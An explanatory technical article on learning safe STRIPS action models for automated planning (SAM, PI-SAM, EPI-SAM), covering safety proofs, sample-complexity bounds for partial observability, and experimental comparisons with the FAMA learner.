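# Safe action model learning with missing observations, random effects and several agents

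## Learning an action model that never permits a failing plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. A program called a planner computes the sequence before the agent acts. It needs an action model, which describes when an agent can take each action and what the action changes. People mostly write action models by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Many programs instead learn the model from records of earlier runs, such as those collected while a human operator steered a robot. Most of these programs produce a model that is only roughly right, so a plan based on it can fail partway through because an action turns out to be impossible or has a result the model did not predict.

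An agent that can replan and retry can tolerate a failed plan. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers agents that cannot, such as a team of nano-robots delivering a drug inside a human body. It proposes an algorithm, now called SAM (Safe Action Model learning), that learns a model permitting an action only where the recorded runs guarantee its outcome. A planner that uses this model never produces a failing plan, but it sometimes finds no plan for a problem that has one. Much of the theory concerns how often that happens and how many recorded runs are needed to make it rare.

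### States, actions and plans

A fluent is a fact about the world that is true or false in each state, such as "the door is open". For example, four fluents could describe a robot in a small building: at-door, holding-key, door-open and light-on. A literal is a fluent or its negation, so door-open and ¬door-open ("the door is not open") are both literals. A state is a set of literals, one for each fluent, so four fluents give 16 possible states.

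An action has two sets of literals, its preconditions and its effects. The preconditions must all hold before the agent can take the action, and the effects all hold afterwards. Anything the effects do not mention stays the same. Formally, an action a is applicable in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state consists of eff(a) plus every literal of s whose negation is not in eff(a). The format goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 planning system, and is deliberately restrictive. A precondition is a list of literals joined by "and", with no "or", and an action's effects do not depend on the state in which it is taken.

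The robot's action unlock has the preconditions at-door and holding-key and the single effect door-open. (Unlocking and opening are the same here.) The light is irrelevant to this action, but a learner does not start with that information.

A planning problem consists of a starting state and a goal, which is a set of literals that should hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. If the robot starts in the corridor without the key, one plan for the goal door-open is to pick up the key, go to the door and unlock it. A trajectory records a run of a plan as an alternating sequence of actions and states, from the starting state to the last. Each transition in a trajectory consists of an action and the states immediately before and after it.

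### Three rules for reading a transition

The learner has the names of the fluents and actions and a pile of trajectories, and it has to work out the preconditions and effects. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, state the inferences as three rules. Given a transition from state s through action a to state s′:

1. Not a precondition: a literal that is false in s is not a precondition of a, since the agent took the action anyway.
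2. Not an effect: a literal that is false in s′ is not an effect of a.
3. Must be an effect: a literal that is false in s and true in s′ is an effect of a.

These three rules restate the definition of an action as conditions for ruling out models, so the models that remain are exactly those consistent with the records.

SAM starts with the most restrictive model possible, in which every action has every literal as a precondition and no effects. The action unlock, for example, has eight preconditions, including both door-open and ¬door-open, so the model does not permit it in any state. The algorithm then goes through the transitions, deleting preconditions by rule 1 and adding effects by rule 3. Rule 2 has nothing to delete because the list of effects starts empty.

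Suppose the records contain two uses of unlock. In both, the robot stands at the closed door holding the key, and afterwards the door is open. The light is on throughout the first use and off throughout the second.

| Stage | Preconditions of unlock | Effects of unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Before any record | all eight literals | none |
| After the first record | at-door, holding-key, ¬door-open, light-on | door-open |
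| After the second record | at-door, holding-key, ¬door-open | door-open |
| The true action | at-door, holding-key | door-open |

The first record shows the effect of unlock and rules out as preconditions the four literals that were false when the robot acted. The model then permits unlock only when the light is on, so a robot that faces the closed door in the dark and cannot work the switch gets no plan. In the second record, unlock succeeds in the dark, so the learner removes light-on from the preconditions.

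The learned action still has one precondition that the true action lacks, ¬door-open. Rule 1 did not remove it because the door was closed in both records. Rule 1 could remove it only with a record of somebody unlocking a door that was already open, which operators rarely do.

The surplus precondition cannot make a plan fail, because it only restricts when the action can be used. The true action is applicable in 4 of the 16 states, and the learned model permits it in 2 of those 4 and nowhere else. This restriction can reduce coverage, the range of problems for which the planner finds a plan. It does not do so in this example, since unlocking an open door achieves nothing. But if unlock also switched off an alarm, a robot that started with the door open and the alarm armed would have no permitted way to switch it off, although the real action would work.

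The records need to name the action at every step. Juba (2024) points out in *Action Model Learning Guarantees* that without names, every transition might be a separate action. A safe learner could then permit each action only in the exact state in which it was recorded, so it would be memorising rather than learning.

### Why the learned model is safe

A learned action model is safe if, in every state where it permits an action, the action is actually applicable and its real result is exactly the state the model predicts. A model that permits no actions is therefore safe, though useless. A safe model's list of effects can also be incomplete, so the proof of safety must show that the missing effects would not change the result in any state where the model permits the action.

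For each action, SAM learns preconditions pre and effects eff. The action's actual preconditions and effects are pre\* and eff\*. The learned set pre contains all of pre\*. Initially, pre contains every literal, and SAM deletes a literal only if it was false in some state where the agent took the action. Every literal in pre\* holds in such states, so SAM never deletes any of them. The action is therefore applicable in every state where the learned model permits it.

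Second, eff contains only true effects. A literal enters eff only if it was false before the action and true after it. Only the action could have caused that change.

The remaining case is a true effect ℓ that SAM missed. Since ℓ is an effect, it was true after every recorded use of the action. If it had been false before any of those uses, rule 3 would have added it to eff. So ℓ was true before all of them, and rule 1 never deleted it from pre. The learned model therefore permits the action only in states where ℓ already holds, and making ℓ true there changes nothing. The predicted state matches the real one, so the model is safe.

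If the real unlock action also tightened the robot's grip, for example, holding-key would technically be one of its effects. SAM would never learn this effect, because the robot was already holding the key before every recorded use. The omission would not matter, because the learned model already has holding-key as a precondition of unlock.

This argument does not rely on probability, and it holds for any number of records, however unrepresentative they are. It also extends from single actions to whole plans, since each step produces exactly the state that the planner predicted. Juba points out that the planner can therefore impose further safety requirements on the predicted states, and the real states will meet them too. For example, if the robot must never leave the door open in the dark, the planner only needs to find a plan in which this never happens according to the learned model.

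*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) shows, by considering all the consistent models at once, that no learner can permit more than SAM and be just as safe. After the two records of unlock, any subset of the three remaining literals could be the true precondition, which makes eight possibilities. The true effects must include door-open and might include at-door and holding-key, which makes four. So there are 32 possible models of unlock, any of which could be the true one. SAM's model permits exactly those transitions that all 32 permit. A learner that permitted unlock in any other state would be unsafe, because at least one of the 32 models forbids it there.

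Their analysis also covers records of failed attempts, which SAM does without. Such records turn out to be no help to a safe model. A failed attempt to unlock the door without the key can confirm that holding-key is a precondition, but it cannot show that some other literal isn't one, and only the removal of preconditions enlarges what the model permits. (Failures do help with the opposite kind of model, one that permits everything not yet ruled out.)

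### How many trajectories it takes

Safety alone is easy to achieve, so a safe model should also be judged by how much it lets the planner do. No finite number of records can guarantee that the learner finds the true model, because some action may never appear in them or may appear only in a narrow range of states. Stern and Juba therefore settled for a statistical guarantee in the tradition of "probably approximately correct" learning.

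Suppose that problems come from a fixed probability distribution, which can be arbitrary and unknown. Each training trajectory records a successful solution to a problem drawn from this distribution. A learner is approximately complete if, with probability at least 1−δ over the training data, the learned model fails on at most a fraction ε of the solvable problems drawn from the same distribution.

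ε is the share of future problems that the user is willing to leave unsolved. δ is the risk that the training sample is unrepresentative, in which case the unsolved share may exceed ε. For instance, every recorded run might by chance have taken place with the light on. A "failure" here means only that the planner returns no plan. The chance that a plan it does return will go wrong is zero.

For |A| actions and |F| fluents, the following number m of trajectories is enough:

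m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ))

The bound in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) takes this form when every fluent is visible. In the proof, a model is bad if a fresh trajectory has a chance of more than ε of containing a step that the model forbids. SAM's output never forbids a step in its training data, because rule 1 would have deleted the offending precondition. So SAM can return a particular bad model only if none of the m training trajectories contains a step that the model forbids, which has probability at most (1−ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). For each pair of an action and a fluent, the precondition can contain the fluent, its negation or neither, and so can the effect, which gives 3^(2|A||F|) possible models. The chance that SAM returns any bad model is therefore at most 3^(2|A||F|) · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving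 for m gives the bound.

A model that is not bad solves most problems. Suppose a new problem is drawn, along with the trajectory that a demonstrator would have produced for it. With probability at least 1−ε, the learned model permits every step of that trajectory. Because the model is safe, it also predicts every state correctly, so the demonstrator's plan is valid in the learned model, and a planner that searches exhaustively will find that plan or another valid one. This is also why the persistent precondition ¬door-open does little harm. If demonstrators almost never unlock open doors, then almost every future problem can be solved without doing so, as the demonstrator's own solution shows.

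For a domain with 10 actions and 50 fluents, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sum inside the bracket is 2 ln 3 × 500 (about 1,098.6) plus ln 20 (about 3.0). Dividing by ε gives roughly 11,000 trajectories. Almost all of that comes from the first term, so lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 39 trajectories. Halving ε doubles the total.

Stern and Juba's original theorem gives a different bound, (2 ln d · |A|/ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)), where |X| is the number of state variables and d is the largest number of values that any of them can take. With yes-or-no variables and the same figures as before, it comes to about 8,130. This number is lower because Stern and Juba undercount the possible preconditions of an action. They give each variable d options, one for each value, and leave out the option that the precondition does not mention the variable. For yes-or-no variables, they therefore count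 two options where there should be three, and the later papers count three. With either count, the bound grows at nearly the same rate, linearly in the number of fluents and linearly or slightly faster in the number of actions.

The figure of 11,000 is for the worst case. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) proves that no safe learner can improve on its dependence on |A|, |F|, ε and δ by more than a constant factor. The figure is far too high as a forecast for an ordinary domain, however. Juba and colleagues ran the version of SAM for actions with parameters on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, and it recovered the real action model in every one from at most two trajectories.

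Stern and Juba's guarantee covers future problems only if they come from the same source as the training problems. A robot trained in one building and sent to another remains safe if actions work the same way there, but it may not be able to do much. The guarantee also covers only the share of problems that the operator who provided the demonstrations could have solved, because no trajectories exist for the others.

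A user can fully trust a plan from a safe model, but should put much less trust in the planner's failure to find one. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 problems are solvable and that the model misses a full tenth of those (ε = 0.1). The planner then finds no plan 190 times, 100 times because none exists and 90 times because the model is too cautious, so nearly half of its "no plan" answers are wrong. Reducing that share to 5% requires an ε of about 0.006, which raises the bound for the domain with 10 actions and 50 fluents to about 188,000 trajectories.

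### Actions with parameters

So far, unlock has been a single action for a single door. In a building with 20 doors and 20 keys, where any key opens any door, there are 400 unlock actions, and a learner that treats them separately has to observe each one. Planning languages avoid this repetition by using lifted actions, which have parameters in place of particular objects. For example, unlock(?door, ?key) requires at(?door) and holding(?key), and makes open(?door) true. Filling in the parameters gives a grounded action, such as unlock(door-7, key-3).

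Juba and colleagues extended SAM to lifted actions. When the robot unlocks door-7 with key-3, the learner replaces door-7 with ?door and key-3 with ?key wherever they occur, then applies the same three rules. The learner can therefore use one record to learn about all 400 cases. Lifting also prevents some needless preconditions, because the preconditions of a lifted action can mention only the action's own parameters. In Stern and Juba's worked example, with a truck and a package, the action of driving from A to B still required the package to be at one particular place after the first trajectory, and it took another trajectory to remove that precondition. A lifted drive action has only a truck and two locations as parameters, so its preconditions can't mention the package.

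The sample bound replaces the product |A| · |F| with the number of ways to match a fluent's parameters to an action's parameters, which does not depend on the number of objects. (Formally, this is the sum over all pairs of a lifted fluent F and a lifted action A of the product, over object types t, of arity(A,t)^arity(F,t), where arity counts the parameters of that type.) For unlock there are four ways, one each for at, holding, open and light-on, which counts once even though it has no parameters. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for unlock alone is 118 trajectories. With the 400 grounded actions and the corresponding 61 grounded fluents, it would be about 536,000.

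Replacing objects by parameters works only if it is clear which parameter each object came from. The injective binding assumption ensures this by requiring that, in every recorded action, each parameter stands for a different object. Unlocking always satisfies the assumption, since a door is never a key, but an action on two doors, such as link(?x, ?y), can violate it. Suppose the only record of this action is link(door-1, door-1), after which door-1 is alarmed. The effect could belong to ?x, to ?y or to both, so a safe model cannot permit linking two different doors unless both already have their alarms set. A later record of link(door-1, door-2) in which door-2 stays without an alarm would show that the effect belongs to ?x. For such cases, Juba and colleagues give an extended algorithm that splits an ambiguous action into several variants, each permitted only where its outcome is certain.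 The number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved ambiguities.

### What the three rules take for granted

The rules depend on three assumptions about the records. First, every fluent must be visible in every state. If a record does not show whether the door was open before the robot turned the key, the learner cannot use rule 3 to establish that unlock opened it. Second, effects must be deterministic, meaning that an action always does the same thing. If the lock jams one time in ten, a record will eventually show the door still closed after unlock, and rule 2 will remove the effect that rule 3 had already confirmed. Third, only one action may happen per step. If a second robot flips the light switch while the first is turning the key, rule 3 will add light-on to the effects of unlock, and a planner will eventually use unlock to try to turn on the light.

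## Learning from traces with missing facts: PI-SAM

SAM needs records that show every fluent in every state, which are hard to get outside a simulator. A camera may point the wrong way, or a sensor's message may get lost. *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) adds that sensors normally take readings at fixed intervals and miss what happens in between. PI-SAM (Partial Information SAM), an algorithm by Le and colleagues, learns from records with gaps. Its models are as safe as SAM's, but it needs more records to make them equally useful, and for some kinds of gap no number of records is enough.

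A literal is masked in a recorded state if the record does not show whether it is true. A masking function takes a complete trajectory, hides some of the values in its states and changes nothing else, so the learner still has the name of every action and the number of states. Le and colleagues also assume that the visible values are correct, which they consider reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

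### One fluent that nobody sees

Suppose the records never show whether the light is on. They are then consistent with unlock working only with the light on, only with the light off, or either way. Since unlock could fail whether the light is on or off, a safe learner cannot permit it in any state.

The same argument applies to every other action. If a single fluent is always hidden, even one unrelated to anything the robot does, a safe learner's model permits no actions, and more records do not help.

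Lifted actions reduce this problem somewhat, because their preconditions can mention only their own parameters. A hidden fact about keys would block unlock but not an action that involves no key. The light has no parameters, though, so it could be a precondition of any action. An engineer who is sure that the light is irrelevant could delete it from the list of fluents, but the model's safety would then depend on the engineer being right.

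### Seeing both sides of an action

Like SAM, PI-SAM starts with every literal as a precondition of every action and with no effects. It then checks each fluent in each transition. If the fluent is visible both immediately before and immediately after the action, PI-SAM deletes the fluent's literal that was false before the action from the preconditions. If the fluent's value changed, PI-SAM also adds the new value to the effects. If the fluent is masked in either state, PI-SAM learns nothing about it from that transition, but it can still learn about the other fluents.

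This looks wasteful because Rule 1 involves only the state before the action. Under this rule, a literal that is false before an action is not a precondition of it. If a record shows a closed door just before the robot used unlock, then door-open is not a precondition of unlock, whatever happened next, and the learner could apparently delete it at once.

Deleting a precondition is risky because it permits the action in new states, where a safe model must predict the result. Suppose that in the only record of unlock, the door is closed before the action and masked after it. A learner that deleted the precondition door-open would permit unlock at a closed door. Rule 3 needs the door's value both before and after the action, so the learner would have no evidence that unlock opens the door, and its model would predict that the door stays closed. Suppose also that the learner has seen unlock switch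 off an alarm, and that the goal is to have the alarm off and the door still closed. The planner would return unlock as a one-step plan, and the robot would leave the door open.

PI-SAM keeps door-open as a precondition until a record also shows the door's state after the action. The table below traces the unlock action through three incomplete records. In each, the robot stands at the closed door with the key.

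| Stage | Fluents visible on both sides | Preconditions of unlock | Effects of unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any record | | all eight literals | none |
| After the first record (light on) | at-door, holding-key | at-door, holding-key, door-open, ¬door-open, light-on, ¬light-on | none |
| After the second record (light off) | door-open, light-on | at-door, holding-key, ¬door-open, ¬light-on | door-open |
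| After the third record (light on) | light-on | at-door, holding-key, ¬door-open | door-open |

After the first record, the model still doesn't permit unlock in any state, because no door is both open and closed. In general, PI-SAM permits an action only after every fluent has been observed both before and after it at least once. With the third record, the model reaches the point that SAM reached with two complete records.

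SAM's safety proof relies on every missed effect still being among the preconditions. PI-SAM preserves this property by deleting a literal from the preconditions only when its fluent is visible both before and after the action. If the deleted literal is an effect of the action, it becomes true in that same record, so PI-SAM adds it to the effects in the same step. This holds regardless of how the gaps arose.

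### Bounded concealment

A coverage guarantee does need such an assumption, as the example of the permanently hidden light shows. Le and colleagues assume bounded concealment, which means that if a literal is not a precondition of an action and is false when an agent takes that action, the corresponding fluent is visible both before and after the action with probability at least η.

For unlock, the literal light-on is false in the dark, so its value must be observed both before and after the action in at least a fraction η of the uses in the dark. The same must hold for uses with the light on, where ¬light-on is false. The condition also covers fluents that are preconditions. Unlock requires holding-key, so ¬holding-key is not a precondition and is false every time unlock is used. PI-SAM can rule it out only if the value of holding-key is observed both before and after at least one use.

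The assumption comes from a more general theory of learning rules from incomplete examples. Michael's *Learning from Partial Observations* proposed treating the loss of information as a random masking process. *Partial observability and learnability* (Michael, 2010) then showed that a rule that never contradicts the visible facts is also accurate on the hidden ones, but with a discount that depends on how adversarially the information is hidden.

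*Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) restates the result in terms of η. Suppose a rule fails in more than a fraction ε of cases, and each failure is visible with probability at least η. Then a random example shows the rule failing with probability at least ηε. Conversely, if the masking process does not meet the condition for η, there is some rule for which at most a fraction η of failures are visible. The factor η comes from the data, so a cleverer way of checking rules against visible values would not remove it. In action model learning, the rules being checked are statements such as "whenever the robot uses unlock, the light is on".

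### The bound and its proof

Under η-bounded concealment, PI-SAM is approximately complete with parameters ε and δ if the number m of trajectories satisfies

m ≥ (1/(ε·η)) · (2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ))

This is SAM's bound divided by η. The proof by Le and colleagues uses a property called ε-adequacy. A model is ε-adequate if the probability that a new trajectory contains a step the model gets wrong is at most ε. The model gets a step wrong if the state before the action violates one of the model's preconditions for that action, or if the action makes a false literal true and the model does not list that literal as an effect.

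If a model is not ε-adequate, more than a fraction ε of trajectories contain a step that it gets wrong. The error is either a surplus precondition or a missing effect. In both cases, the literal responsible was false when the agent took the action, so it is not a real precondition and bounded concealment applies to it. With probability at least η, the record therefore shows the literal's fluent both before and after the action. PI-SAM then deletes the surplus precondition or adds the missing effect, and it never reverses either change, so its final output cannot be the inadequate model. Each training trajectory thus rules this model out with probability at least εη, compared with ε for complete records.

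The rest of the calculation is the same as for SAM, with εη in place of ε, and gives the bound. (SAM's count of 3^(2|A||F|) possible models allows a precondition to contain a fluent, its negation or neither, whereas PI-SAM can also leave both. But it does so only if it has learned no effect on that fluent either. Preconditions and effects together have eight possible combinations for each action and fluent, and the bound allows for nine.)

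An ε-adequate model that is also safe solves at least a fraction 1−ε of new problems, for the same reason as with SAM.

If each value is visible with probability q, independently of the others, then a fluent is visible both before and after an action with probability q², so η = q². For the earlier domain with 10 actions and 50 fluents, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, SAM's bound was about 11,000 trajectories. PI-SAM's bound is about 122,000 when q = 0.3 (η = 0.09) and 1.1 million when q = 0.1 (η = 0.01).

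Le and colleagues describe the same case differently, letting α be the probability that a value is masked. They mistakenly give the chance of seeing both sides as α², when it should be (1−α)². If one value in ten is masked, a fluent is visible on both sides 81% of the time, and the bound rises only to about 13,600 trajectories. Using α² would give 1.1 million, as if nine values in ten were masked.

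The bound depends on the smallest η for any action and literal. If 49 of the 50 fluents are always visible and the last is visible both before and after an action only 1% of the time, the bound is still 1.1 million, although PI-SAM would quickly learn everything about the other 49.

### Does the cost really grow with the inverse square?

Le and colleagues tested this on five domains from the International Planning Competition, counting the transitions each learner needed to get the preconditions right. They label the conditions η = 0.3 and η = 0.1 and call these masking probabilities. The figures make sense only if the labels give the chance that a value is visible, here called the visibility, because complete records are labelled 1.0 and PI-SAM needs far more data at 0.1 than at 0.3. On this reading, the η of the theorem is the square of the label, 0.09 or 0.01.

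| Domain | Everything visible (SAM) | Visibility 0.3 (PI-SAM) | Multiple of SAM's number | Visibility 0.1 (PI-SAM) | Multiple of SAM's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 9.2 | 563 | 93.8 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 10.2 | 476 | 95.2 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 10.5 | 355 | 88.8 |
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 95 | 95.0 |
| Npuzzle | 1 | 9 | 9.0 | 92 | 92.0 |

If the number of transitions needed scales with the inverse square of visibility, PI-SAM should need 11.1 times as many as SAM at visibility 0.3 and 100 times as many at 0.1. The measured factors are 9 to 10.5 at 0.3 and 89 to 95 at 0.1. If 0.3 and 0.1 had been masking probabilities instead, the factors would have been about 2 and 1.2.

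Le and colleagues take this as confirmation that their bound is tight. The result supports the factor 1/η, but they did not vary ε or δ, or separate the effects of the number of actions and fluents. The absolute numbers are also small. Sokoban runs average 28 steps, so 563 transitions amount to about 20 runs.

The measured factors are slightly better than expected if the experiment masked each fluent separately. PI-SAM would then have had to wait for the slowest fluent, which with three fluents takes about 1.8 times as long as waiting for one. The factors fit better if the experiment hid whole states at a time. In that case, gaps scattered over individual fluents would slow learning more than the table indicates.

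### Comparison with a learner that guesses

Like PI-SAM, Aineto and colleagues' learner FAMA accepts incomplete records, but it has no safety guarantee. It turns learning into a planning problem. A planner starts with empty actions, adds preconditions and effects one by one, then replays the recorded runs with the resulting model to check that it reproduces everything observed. FAMA can work with much larger gaps than PI-SAM. At the extreme, it needs only the first state of a run and part of the last, with no actions named.

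FAMA accepts any model that passes the replay, and usually many do. Suppose the robot unlocks the door and then presses the light switch, and the door's state is masked between the two actions. A model in which the switch opens the door passes the replay, and so does one in which the unlock action opens it. FAMA returns only one model and doesn't indicate which parts of it are guesses.

Le and colleagues compared the two learners on ten competition domains at both levels of visibility. They measured precision and recall on three test runs per domain and averaged the results over three repetitions. For preconditions, precision is the share of transitions the learned model permits that are really possible, and recall is the share of really possible transitions that the model permits. Each learner had a time limit of 60 seconds. They set the number of training runs, between 1 and 10, at the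 point where FAMA's results began to deteriorate or it reached the time limit, so the choice did not favour PI-SAM.

PI-SAM's precision was 1.00 everywhere because it never deletes a real precondition or adds a false effect. In Gripper, Hanoi, Npuzzle and Sokoban, every learner had a recall of 1.00. The table gives the results for preconditions in the other six domains. Each cell shows the result at visibility 0.3, then at 0.1.

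| Domain | FAMA precision | FAMA recall | PI-SAM recall | EPI-SAM* recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
| Depot | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Ferry | 0.85 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Floortile | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| Parking | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
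| Transport | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

At visibility 0.3, PI-SAM's recall was at least as high as FAMA's in all ten domains, even though one would expect a cautious learner to permit less than one that guesses. At 0.1, its recall was lower in three domains (Blocks, Ferry and Parking) and higher in two. In Transport at visibility 0.3, almost a quarter of the transitions that FAMA's model permitted were impossible. PI-SAM was also somewhat faster. At visibility 0.1 it took between 15 and 53 seconds, while FAMA reached the 60-second limit in six domains.

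More data never makes PI-SAM's model worse, because every deletion is correct and permanent. FAMA may produce a different guess each time data is added. In Blocks at visibility 0.3, increasing the training runs from three to five and then seven raised PI-SAM's precondition recall from 0.90 to 0.92 and then 0.93. FAMA's precondition precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87 and then returned to 0.90.

EPI-SAM*, in the last column, is a simplified version of EPI-SAM, a second algorithm by Le and colleagues that combines evidence from several steps. Its recall is at most 0.03 above PI-SAM's, for both preconditions and effects. Its precision is also 1.00 in every domain, but it is not safe, because it can delete a precondition without evidence of what the action does to that fluent. This is the mistake that left the door open in the earlier example. False effects lower precision but missing ones do not,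 so a perfect score does not establish that a model is safe, and PI-SAM's safety rests on the proof instead.

These experiments are small, and the two sets of results do not fully agree. At visibility 0.1, a single Hanoi run, about 31 steps on average, was enough for perfect recall in the comparison with FAMA, but the other set of results puts the number of transitions needed at 95. FAMA is also no longer the obvious method to compare against. In *Lifted action models learning from partial traces*, Lamanna, Saetti and Gerevini (2025) first use logical rules to fill some of the gaps, then learn from what is visible before and after each action. They report better results than a state-of-the-art method on a large set of benchmark domains.

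### When gaps are harmless and when they are not

All the tests of PI-SAM used random masking, which satisfies bounded concealment automatically. The assumption is plausible whenever the cause of a gap is unrelated to the fact it hides. Juba gives the example of a noisy transmission in which only parts of each message survive. A loose cable or an overloaded network would leave similar gaps in the robot's records.

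Gaps that depend on the hidden value are more troublesome. Juba mentions surveys in which people with unusually high or low incomes tend to leave the income question blank. Similarly, the robot's camera might record nothing usable in the dark. Every record of unlocking in the dark is then blank, so η is 0. PI-SAM never deletes light-on from the preconditions, and the learned model never lets the robot unlock a door in the dark. The model is still safe, as it is under any pattern of gaps. But the user could easily miss the problem, because the records might show the state of the light 60% of the time without showing that it was off the other 40%.

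An action can also hide its own effect. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose gripper is outside the camera's view when it picks up a block, so the next image does not show whether the robot is holding the block. If this happens every time, PI-SAM never permits picking up a block, so the robot cannot solve any problem that requires it.

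Kikaj and colleagues tested two image-based learners on images with either random regions or the regions relevant to the action covered. Their own learner, NeSyAM, identified on average 88.3 of 90 real preconditions and effects with random regions covered and 89.3 with the relevant ones covered, compared with 61.3 and 68.0 for an earlier system, ROSAME-I. Covering the relevant regions did slightly less harm, probably because the position of the cover revealed which objects the action involved. A gripper that is out of view provides no such hint. NeSyAM also had a full description of the final state of every run, from which it could work backwards, and it learns a probable model rather than a safe one. Kikaj and colleagues note that false effects in a learned model can lead to wrong predictions.

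The timing of gaps matters even when it is unrelated to the facts they hide. Suppose each fluent is visible in half of all states. If values go missing independently, η is 0.25, and the bound for 10 actions and 50 fluents is about 44,000 trajectories. If the sensors instead fail for whole runs, half the runs are complete, η is 0.5 and about 22,000 trajectories are enough. But if the sensors take a reading only at every second state, no fluent is visible both before and after an action, and PI-SAM permits no actions, however many runs it receives. These readings still contain information, because if the door is closed in one and open in the next, one of the two actions in between must have opened it.

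## Using indirect evidence about missing facts: EPI-SAM

Records can reveal an action's effect on a fluent even if they never show that fluent both before and after the action. EPI-SAM (Extended PI-SAM), the second algorithm by Le and colleagues, uses such evidence, which PI-SAM discards. It outputs a planning problem rather than an ordinary action model. Some effects remain unknown in this problem, and the planner must find a plan that works whatever they are.

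Suppose three records of unlock show the state of the light only once each:

1. The light is off just before unlock and masked afterwards.
2. The light is masked before unlock and off just afterwards.
3. The light is masked before unlock and on just afterwards.

PI-SAM learns nothing about the light from these records, so it keeps both light-on and ¬light-on as preconditions and never permits unlock. Together, though, the records show that neither is a precondition. In the first, the robot unlocked the door in the dark, so light-on is not a precondition. In the second, the light was off afterwards, so unlock does not switch it on. In the third, the light was on afterwards, so unlock does not switch it off. Since unlock does not change the light, the light in the third record was also on before the action, so ¬light-on is not a precondition either.

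### Clauses for unknown effects

For every literal ℓ and action a, EPI-SAM has a variable IsEff(ℓ, a), which is true if ℓ is an effect of a. EPI-SAM expresses what the records imply about these variables as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must be true. Some clauses rule out contradictory effects, such as an action that both opens and closes the door.

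The other clauses come from masked stretches. Whenever a record shows ℓ to be true, EPI-SAM goes back to the last earlier state in which the record shows ℓ's value, or to the start of the record if there is none. If the actions in between are a₁, …, aₖ, it adds the following clauses:

- If ℓ was false at the start of the stretch, some action made it true: IsEff(ℓ, a₁) ∨ … ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aₖ).
- The last action did not make ℓ false: ¬IsEff(¬ℓ, aₖ).
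- If an earlier action aⱼ made ℓ false, a later one made it true again: ¬IsEff(¬ℓ, aⱼ) ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aⱼ₊₁) ∨ … ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aₖ).

For a stretch of one action, this amounts to SAM's rules about effects. Longer stretches can leave several explanations open. Suppose the robot stands at the closed door with the key, uses unlock and then uses switch-on, which turns on the light. The record shows the door closed at the start and open at the end but not in between. All other fluents are visible throughout. EPI-SAM adds three clauses about the door:

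- IsEff(door-open, unlock) ∨ IsEff(door-open, switch-on)
- ¬IsEff(¬door-open, switch-on)
- ¬IsEff(¬door-open, unlock) ∨ IsEff(door-open, switch-on)

Each of the two actions might open the door, close it or leave it alone, which makes nine combinations. Four of them are consistent with the clauses. The last two columns of the table show whether the door would end up open or closed if the robot started at the closed door and used the two actions in either order.

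| What unlock does to the door | What switch-on does to the door | Unlock, then switch-on | Switch-on, then unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens it | opens it | open | open |
| opens it | nothing | open | open |
| nothing | opens it | open | open |
| closes it | opens it | open | closed |

The record does not exclude the last combination, odd as it looks, because closing a closed door changes nothing. FAMA would pick one combination, while EPI-SAM keeps all four until further records narrow them down. A single record in which the door is closed just after switch-on would be enough to rule out switch-on as the action that opens the door, so unlock must have opened it.

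### Testing preconditions by contradiction

Like PI-SAM, EPI-SAM starts with every literal as a precondition of every action. But it deletes a literal if any record shows it false just before the action, even if the fluent is masked afterwards. This would be unsafe in PI-SAM, whose model has to predict a single result, but EPI-SAM can leave the result unknown. If the door was closed before the only recorded use of unlock and its state was masked afterwards, EPI-SAM permits unlock at a closed door but treats the door's state afterwards as unknown. It would therefore never return unlock as a plan to switch off an alarm and keep the door closed.

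If no record shows ℓ false before action a, EPI-SAM tries a proof by contradiction. It assumes that ℓ is a precondition of a and fills in ℓ as true before every recorded use of a. Next it looks for actions that cannot affect ℓ. An action that sets a fluent gives it the same value every time, so if the records show ℓ true after one use of an action and false after another, that action does not affect ℓ. ℓ must then have the same value before and after each use of that action. If the filled-in records show different values, the assumption was wrong and EPI-SAM deletes ℓ from the preconditions of a. Otherwise, it carries the known value across the step and removes the step from the record. This can reveal the value of ℓ after another action, so the algorithm repeats the search.

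In the example with the light, if ¬light-on were a precondition of unlock, the light would have been off before all three uses of unlock. The light was off after one use and on after another, so unlock does not affect it. But in the third record the light would have gone from off to on, which is a contradiction.

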